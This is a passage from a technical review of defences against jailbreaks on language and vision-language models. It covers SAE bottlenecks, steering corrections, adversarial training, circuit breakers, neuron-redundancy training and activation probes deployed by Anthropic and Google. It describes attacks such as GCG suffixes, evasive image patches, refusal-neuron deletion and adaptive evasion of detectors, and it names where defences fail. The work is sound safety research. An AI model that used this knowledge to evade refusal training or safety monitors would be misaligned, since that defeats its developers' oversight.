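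Simpler defences did better in some of these tests. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompt raised Llama's score on the twelve attacks to 77.3 with no measured loss of usefulness. With a commercial moderation filter screening prompts, the four models scored between 79 and 84. The comparison is biased towards the filter, because the usefulness figures don't count harmless prompts that it might block. Against PAIR, the filter reached only 36 to 39, and CC-Delta could score higher with a greater loss of usefulness.

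### Sending everything through an SAE

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs as a defence without selecting any features. At one middle layer, they replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and discarded the remainder, which CC-Delta adds back, so every later layer receives only what a limited number of features can express.

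The tests covered six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and about 218 harmful requests. The attacks were adaptive, because the attacker optimized each suffix against the model with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in place. For GCG, which uses gradients to choose the suffix, adding the SAE lowered the median attack success rate from 55.0% to 19.05%. For BEAST, which extends several candidate suffixes token by token and keeps the most promising, the median fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

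The results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows the success rates for GCG attacks and for harmful requests without a suffix.

| Model | No SAE, suffix made for it | SAE, old suffix | SAE, suffix made through it | No SAE, no suffix | SAE, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 29.6% | 1.8% |
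| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 52.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 18.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 48.6% | 16.1% |

In the two smaller Gemma models, old suffixes almost stopped working, but new ones optimized through the SAE restored much of the lost attack success. Testing only the old suffixes would have made the defence look three or four times as strong as it was.

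The Llama results are odd. In the 8-billion-weight model, suffixes made for the SAE version succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for old suffixes and 26.1% for no suffix. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use an old suffix or none, so the search must have missed better attacks. If the attacker uses the best of the three options for each model, the median success rate with the SAE is 25%, still less than half the rate without it.

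In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE also raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients during the attack search from 0.50 to 0.80, and the search ended with a 31% higher loss. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that the SAE leaves fewer routes for an attack. They reject the alternative that it merely hides useful gradients, because gradients still pass through it. But those gradients could still be a poor guide to which token to change. BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, had a lower success rate with the SAE, but this doesn't settle the question because BEAST was a weak attack to begin with. In four of the six undefended models, its suffixes worked less often than the plain request.

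Sparser SAEs gave more protection. In Gemma-2-9B, old suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active per token, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310. Protection also depended on the layer. Old suffixes worked on 77.3% of requests in the undefended model, compared with 0.9% with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE at layer 7 stopped all of them, while one at layer 23 stopped none. These comparisons measure how well old attacks carry over to a changed model, and none of them tests attacks adapted to the defense.

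Saiyed and colleagues did not test general ability, so it is unknown how much the SAE reduces ordinary performance. They did test harmful requests without a suffix, which sometimes succeeded more often with the SAE, as in Llama-3.1-8B. A model limited to 11 features per token could easily become much less useful, and a confused model would also give fewer harmful answers. On existing jailbreak prompts, harmful answers fell on average from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A check for typical refusal phrases showed no increase in refusals, so the improvement may come partly from less useful answers.

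The protection seems to come from the bottleneck itself rather than from removing particular harmful features, because no one chose any features to remove and protection grew as the number of active features fell. Saiyed and colleagues have only weak evidence for their other claim, that attacks converge on a shared set of features. The features activated by different suffixes had an average intersection over union of 0.36, barely more than the 0.33 between different pieces of random text. The overlap between suffixes and random text was 0.09. A better test of where the protection comes from would replace the SAE with another kind of compression, or with random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error. If either gave the same protection with the same loss of performance, the learned features would be irrelevant.

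### Undoing the shift that an image causes

A defence could avoid the fixed limit on steering by measuring how far an attack has lowered the score and adding back only that amount. LOCA does something similar when it restores refusal with a few changes to a jailbreak's activations, but it needs the plain version of the request, which a defender normally doesn't have. When a picture weakens a vision-language model's refusal of a harmful text, the defender can instead run the same text without the picture and compare.

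Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, built a defence called JRS-Rem on this comparison. At each layer, they computed a jailbreak direction *d* of length 1 in the same way as a refusal direction, but pointing from the average of 50 refused harmful prompts to that of 50 successful jailbreaks. For a new prompt, they measured how far the picture moves the activation of the last token along that direction:

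$$s = (h_{\text{with picture}} - h_{\text{text only}}) \cdot d$$

The defence replaces *h* with *h* − *s* *d* just before the model writes its first token if the cosine similarity between the whole shift and *d* exceeds 0.2. This similarity was typically above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless prompts. For example, if a picture lowers a harmful request's refusal score from 8 to 4, the defence applies a correction of 4, while a harmless request's score stays at 2.

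In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, removing the component along the jailbreak direction reduced the attack success rate on one set of harmful prompts with pictures from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Jailbreak directions from two other datasets protected the model about as well as the original one. Adding a typical jailbreak shift to prompts that the model had refused made it comply with 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. This is strong evidence that one direction accounts for much of the effect of these pictures, at least in this model.

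With JRS-Rem, LLaVA's scores on two general tests stayed the same and its score on a third fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.6. The defence was less effective when the text was vague and only the picture revealed the harmful purpose. In LLaVA, 35.3% of these attempts still succeeded. The defence also makes less difference in newer models. Without it, the same kind of prompt succeeded only 2.4% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, and JRS-Rem reduced this to 0.9%. JRS-Rem can't defend against text-only jailbreaks, since there is no picture to leave out.

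*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to spare harmless inputs, by restricting the steering mathematically instead of measuring each picture's effect. Steering vectors made from attacks that changed pixels by up to 16/255 still held the jailbreak rate to 9.0% against changes of 64/255.

### Reversing a layer's contribution

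Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, dispensed with a chosen direction altogether. Their defence watches how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes. If $p_i$ is the share of a head's attention that goes to token *i* out of *K* recent tokens, the normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

This is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM averages *H* over the heads of one layer and compares it with the value at the end of the prompt. A control signal *C*, between 0 and 1, rises when attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt. The defence then rescales what that layer adds to the residual stream at recent tokens:

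$$h' = h_{\text{in}} + \omega R, \qquad \omega = 1 - \beta C$$

Here *R* is the layer's usual contribution and β sets the strength. The defence raises any ω below −1 to −1. An ω of 1 leaves the layer's contribution unchanged, 0 ablates it and −1 reverses it.

Unlike adding a constant vector, reversing a layer's contribution to the refusal score can widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a disguised harmful request enters the layer with a score of 6 and the layer subtracts 2, so the model complies. A harmless but sensitive question enters with 4.5 and the layer adds 1, so the model refuses. Reversing both contributions changes the final scores to 8 and 3.5, so the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reversal moved activations, on average, toward refusal for attacked requests and away from it for harmless ones.

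Across seven kinds of attack, TERM raised the average rate at which models resisted from 38.1% to 97.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 41.4% to 98.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 89.3% in Gemma-2-9B. Refusals of harmless requests fell in all three. In a general test of instruction following, a judge preferred the defended models' answers about half the time, so TERM seems to have done little damage to ordinary answers.

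This result depends on reversing the layer's contribution. When Dang and colleagues ruled out negative values of ω, the defence could at most ablate that contribution, and Llama resisted only 41.7% of attacks, barely more than with no defence. Reversing a contribution also worked better than removing it in the earlier experiments on attention heads.

The benefits vary greatly between models. Resistance rose from 44.6% to 87.0% in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 66.7% to 68.4% in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma3-4B it rose from 42.7% to 63.3%, but so did refusals of harmless requests. The team chose the layer partly by how well its attention entropy distinguished harmful requests from school mathematics problems. The two sets of prompts differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so the entropy may reflect the kind of text more than the presence of an attack.

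### How much the attackers knew

An attacker who knows where in the network a defence acts can target it directly. Tests of these defences differ in whether they allowed the attacker to do so.

| Defence | Change to the activations | Most relevant attack tested | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal feature | holds the feature high | multi-turn conversation | not designed against the steering |
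| CC-Delta | adds a constant vector | PAIR | only through the model's answers |
| SAE insertion | replaces them with a reconstruction | GCG through the SAE | yes |
| JRS-Rem | removes a shift caused by the picture | optimized image patch | yes |
| Null-space steering | adds restricted steering vectors | pixel changes optimized with knowledge of the vectors | yes |
| TERM | rescales one layer's contribution | seven existing attacks | no |

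Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem against an attacker with full access to the defended model, the jailbreak directions and the threshold that triggers the correction. The attacker optimized a patch covering the top quarter of the image to make the model comply while keeping the measured shift below that threshold. On 100 prompts, patches designed against the defence succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time, depending on how much weight the attacker gave to avoiding the correction. A patch designed without knowledge of the defence succeeded 12% of the time.

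The patches were probably weak, so these low rates may overstate how well the defence works. Without any patch, harmful pictures of the same kind succeeded 84.9% of the time in the undefended model and 12.4% in the defended one. With the patch designed without knowledge of the defence, the rates on the smaller sample were 79% and 12%, so optimizing the patch added nothing measurable. The 6% result is also lower than the 12% the attacker got by ignoring the defence. As with the Llama suffixes, this suggests that the search failed to find the best attack.

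An attacker could also target TERM by looking for prompts that keep the model's attention as concentrated during the answer as it was at the end of the prompt, so that the control signal stays low. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

An attack designed to evade a correction can also test where the vulnerability is. If a stronger search found pictures that jailbreak LLaVA without moving its activations along the jailbreak direction, those pictures would have to work by another mechanism. If the search found none but easily broke the undefended model, that would be much better evidence that picture attacks depend on this one direction.

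## Which defences work without knowing where the weakness is?

A developer can make attacks less successful without locating anything, by training the whole network on attacked inputs. Adversarial training does this by solving one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

For each training image *x* with label *y*, the inner search looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss *L* the most. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on that worst case. The gradient corrects each weight in proportion to its influence on the loss, so nobody has to decide which weights are at fault.

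In a linear classifier, the inner search has an exact answer. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the classifier uses the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The worst attack lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the same sum that explained the panda. Averaged over all images, the score that remains is

$$\sum_i \big( w_i\, \mathbb{E}[y x_i] - \varepsilon |w_i| \big)$$

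An input therefore raises this score only if its average association with the label, $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$, is greater than ε. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, an input with an association of 0.02 helps an ordinary classifier but lowers the score of an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training pushes the weight of this input toward zero, along with the weights of thousands of other weak inputs at the same time. Deep networks have no such formula, so developers approximate the inner search with a many-step attack, which makes training take several times as much computation.

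*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024 with the best ordinary ones. The table covers three of the four tests, all using AutoAttack.

| Test and largest change per pixel value | Robust models | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary classifier, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
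| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate under attack, so an attacker could still make it mislabel about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. Part of the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points. Making the models robust probably accounts for the rest.

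Adversarial training does require an assumption about what the attacker can do. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel can't be expected to resist a word written across the picture.

### Disturbing activations instead of prompts

The inner search is much harder for language models, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. A method like GCG may need hundreds of steps to find one suffix for one request. Three training methods from 2024 avoid this long search by working on the model's activations.

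Latent adversarial training moves the search inside the network. If *h* is the activations at a chosen layer and *g* is the rest of the model, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

where *y* is a refusal if the request is harmful. One disturbance can stand in for every prompt that would have the same effect at that layer, including prompts no one has written yet. However, the protection depends on the chosen layer and size limit. If training makes refusal survive any disturbance of length 1, a role-play prompt that moves the activations by 3 may still get through. The search can also waste effort on disturbances that no prompt could produce.

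Refusal-feature adversarial training uses a disturbance that researchers already know is damaging, instead of searching for one. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. This takes less computation than searching, but it assumes that real attacks do something similar to removing that direction.

Circuit breakers target the harmful answer rather than the prompt. Let *h* be the original model's activations on some text and *h′* the activations of the model in training, both at selected layers. Apart from weighting, the loss is

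$$\underbrace{\max\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big)}_{\text{harmful text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert h - h' \rVert}_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

The first term falls to zero once the activations on harmful text are orthogonal to the original ones, which leaves later layers with little they can use to continue the answer. The second term keeps ordinary behaviour the same. In principle, it doesn't matter which jailbreak led to the harmful text. But the method depends on harmful text being recognisable at the selected layers, however an attacker disguises it.

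These defences have fared worse against attackers who adapt to them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, with methods tailored to each, and most failed more than 90% of the time. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite this work to support their view that training models to reject harmful requests isn't yet robust enough, so they developed monitors for Google DeepMind's Gemini models instead.

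### Teaching a model to refuse without its refusal neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, treat localization itself as the weakness. They are concerned with attackers who have a model's weights and can delete the neurons that refusal depends on. Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment (DSA), trains the model to manage without those neurons:

1. For each MLP neuron with activation *a*, estimate how much the loss *L* on refusals would rise if the activation were zero. The score is the average of $\max(0, -a\,\partial L/\partial a)$.
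2. Switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons for the whole of training.
3. At every step, also set a random 15% of the remaining activations to zero, and scale up the others to compensate.
4. Train the MLP weights to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones under these conditions.
5. Switch everything back on.

Step 3 discourages the model from relying on a new small group. If neuron *j* contributes $c_j$ to the refusal signal and each contribution drops out with probability *p*, the variance of the total is

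$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

Suppose the total signal is 10. If ten neurons contribute 1 each, the total typically varies by about 1.3 from step to step. If a thousand neurons contribute 0.01 each, it varies by only 0.13. Training penalises a signal that drops too low, so it favours spreading the signal over more neurons. This also protects against deletion, since removing the five largest contributors takes away half the signal in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

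Xie and colleagues tested nine text models with 1 to 14 billion weights. For each version of each model, they found and deleted about 3,700 of the most important safety neurons, then made 313 harmful requests. The table shows how many succeeded in four of the models.

| Model | Original | After ordinary safety training | After DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 7 |
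| Gemma-7B | 62 | 23 | 11 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 273 | 128 | 3 |

They then attacked Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly, each time finding and deleting the neurons that had become most important. 38 of the 313 requests succeeded with 7,401 neurons deleted, and 39 succeeded with 10,191 deleted. In a separate test, they deleted neurons until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 after DSA.

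The method takes little compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, ranking the neurons took 1.4 minutes and training took 14.6 minutes, with 61 GB of memory. The finished model runs at its usual speed. It refused 4.8% of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, up from 4.0%, and its scores on general tests did not fall. These results depended on the number of neurons switched off. With only 1,000 switched off, no harmful request succeeded after the main deletion attack, but the model answered just 32.5% of harmless prompts.

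Redundancy probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B. Xie and colleagues found that plain supervised training, with neither the fixed mask nor the random one, cut the number of successful requests from 279 to 38 or fewer. Switching neurons off lowered it to 9. The new refusal data, or the way the team trained on it, must explain most of the improvement.

Spreading refusal over more neurons also did not always spread it over more directions. Removing the refusal direction from the original Qwen2.5-7B let 299 of the 313 requests succeed, and after DSA the same attack still let 289 succeed. We would expect this if refusal still depends on a single direction, however many neurons contribute to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, DSA reduced the number of successful requests from 133 to 17. Refusal seems to have become less dependent on that one direction, although nothing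 in the training procedure specifically encourages this.

### Would backups help against a jailbreak prompt?

Xie and colleagues found that, with no neurons deleted, DSA reduced the number of plain harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 14 to 0, as did ordinary safety training. When harmful instructions were written inside pictures, DSA reduced the number that succeeded in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 267 to 1, while ordinary safety training left it at 265. On a different test with unsafe images, 182 of 313 attempts still succeeded in the same model after DSA. They did not test DSA against optimized jailbreak prompts.

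Whether redundancy protects against a jailbreak depends on whether the backups share an input that the attack can weaken. If the attack suppresses eight attention heads and other components can produce a refusal without them, redundancy should help. But suppose a thousand neurons each add 0.01 to the refusal signal because they all depend on the same earlier feature that signals harm. A prompt that weakens that feature by 60% lowers every neuron's contribution by 60%, so the total falls from 10 to 4, the same proportional drop as with only ten neurons.

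One could test this by training one model with DSA and another with plain supervised training on the same data, then optimizing jailbreak prompts separately against each. If the DSA model resisted more of them, spreading refusal over many neurons would help against prompts as well as against deletion. If both models resisted equally, DSA's redundancy would mainly help against attackers who can edit the weights.

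### Detectors that read a sign of attack

A detector can flag an attack without repairing the network. It only needs a reliable sign of the attack somewhere in the activations, even if that sign is unrelated to how the attack works.

Yin and colleagues built a detector from the refusal signals that persist during successful jailbreaks. They measured each component's contribution along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt and standardized it against ordinary requests. They kept the components whose values for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 30%, then averaged the *m* highest standardized values, $z_k$:

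$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

The detector flags the prompt if *Z* exceeds a threshold. The best *m* ranged from 38 in Gemma-2-27B to 875 in Llama-3-8B. Suppressing eight heads had been enough to disable refusal in that Llama model, so a behaviour that a few heads can control may leave signs in hundreds of components.

The detector was tested on ten collections of prompts and scored from 0 to 1, with equal weight given to performance on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3-8B it averaged 0.888, about the same as WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877), two models trained to recognise unsafe text. In Llama-2-7B it averaged only 0.752. The detector's advantage over a model's own refusals was largest on adversarial prompts. On one collection of these, Gemma-2-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976.

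False alarms are a serious problem. The detector in Llama-3-8B flagged 58% of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems often reject them, and the model itself refused 67%. All the attacks came from fixed collections, so the scores don't show how well the detector would work against prompts optimized to lower *Z*. Averaging hundreds of components offers little protection against such prompts if the components all respond to the same earlier signal.

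For image classifiers, Yun and colleagues built a detector based on their finding that attacks often cause unusually large growth at one step between layers. The detector has no clean copy of a suspicious image to compare it with, so it uses two indirect tests. The first uses small networks, trained only on ordinary images, to reconstruct earlier activations from the last ones. These networks tend to reconstruct an attacked image's activations badly. The second test slightly transforms the image and checks whether the output changes more than expected from the internal activations.

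The combined score worked very well against attacks that ignored the detector. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC was 0.999 for the one-step attack, over 0.999 for AutoAttack and 0.960 for a gradient-free attack. It did much worse when the attacker optimized each image to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. The system withstood only 21% to 23% of these attacks when the detector was set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The two goals usually required conflicting changes to the image, but the attacker could still find a compromise.

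Adding the detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised this figure to between 93% and 94%. Most of this increase probably came from the classifier. Letting the detector flag half of all ordinary images, instead of 5%, raised the figure only to 96–97%, whereas the same change with the ordinary classifier raised it from about 22% to around 70%. If most attacks fail to change the label, a detector has little left to catch. The attack may also have been too weak, since even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison kept only 80% of its correct answers under AutoAttack.

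### Activation classifiers in deployed systems

AI companies now use similar detectors in their products. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that joins the activations from all *K* layers into one long vector and estimates the probability of harm at each token:

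$$p_t = \sigma\big(w \cdot [h_{1,t};\, h_{2,t};\, \ldots;\, h_{K,t}] + b\big)$$

Here σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model checks the exchange, and the system combines the two results. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

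On an earlier set of jailbreak attempts, probes that read fewer layers missed more attacks. This suggests that different layers contain complementary signs of harm, although probes that read more layers might also do better just because they have more inputs. The probe's errors overlapped less with a separate language model's errors than the errors of two such models overlapped with each other, so the probe is useful as a second check.

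Human testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts to break the full system. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers of the previous version found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the new version is more robust, though it is certainly cheaper to run. Experts outside the testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

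Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a single layer in the middle of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now in use. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests hidden in very long inputs. If 90 consecutive harmful tokens score +5 and 899,910 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, close to the −1 of a harmless input. The team therefore preferred a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which would be +5 in this example. It missed 3% of such requests and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long inputs.

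This probe was less reliable when the attack changed the wording. It missed 2.4% of requests that used published jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the stories but cost more than 10,000 times as much as the probe. Attackers can also target detectors like these directly, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of these adaptive attacks.

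### What each defence has to locate

None of these methods requires a complete account of how an attack works, but most assume something about location.

| Defence | What the developer must choose or find | When that choice fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | the permitted changes to the input | the attacker makes a different kind of change |
| Latent adversarial training | layers, and the size of the disturbance | the attack acts elsewhere or moves activations farther |
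| Refusal-feature adversarial training | the refusal direction | the attack bypasses refusal in another way |
| Circuit breakers | layers where harmful text is recognisable | the disguise also changes the activations there |
| DSA | the neurons that refusal currently relies on | the backups share a direction or an earlier signal |
| Detection | any activations that reveal an attack | the attack removes the sign or imitates harmless activations |

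Detection depends least on knowing where the weakness is. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and Google's reads one, and neither has to read the activations that cause the failure. But detection needs a sign of harm that the attack doesn't remove, and PAIR's rewritten requests may show none until the model starts to answer.

Training a model with both DSA and refusal-feature adversarial training could cover weaknesses that each method leaves on its own. DSA trains the model to refuse without its main refusal neurons, and refusal-feature adversarial training trains it to refuse without its main refusal direction. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model to test this on, because DSA left its refusals almost entirely dependent on one direction. If it still refused after losing both the neurons and the direction, researchers could search for a new direction and remove that too, to find out whether refusal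 had spread or only moved.
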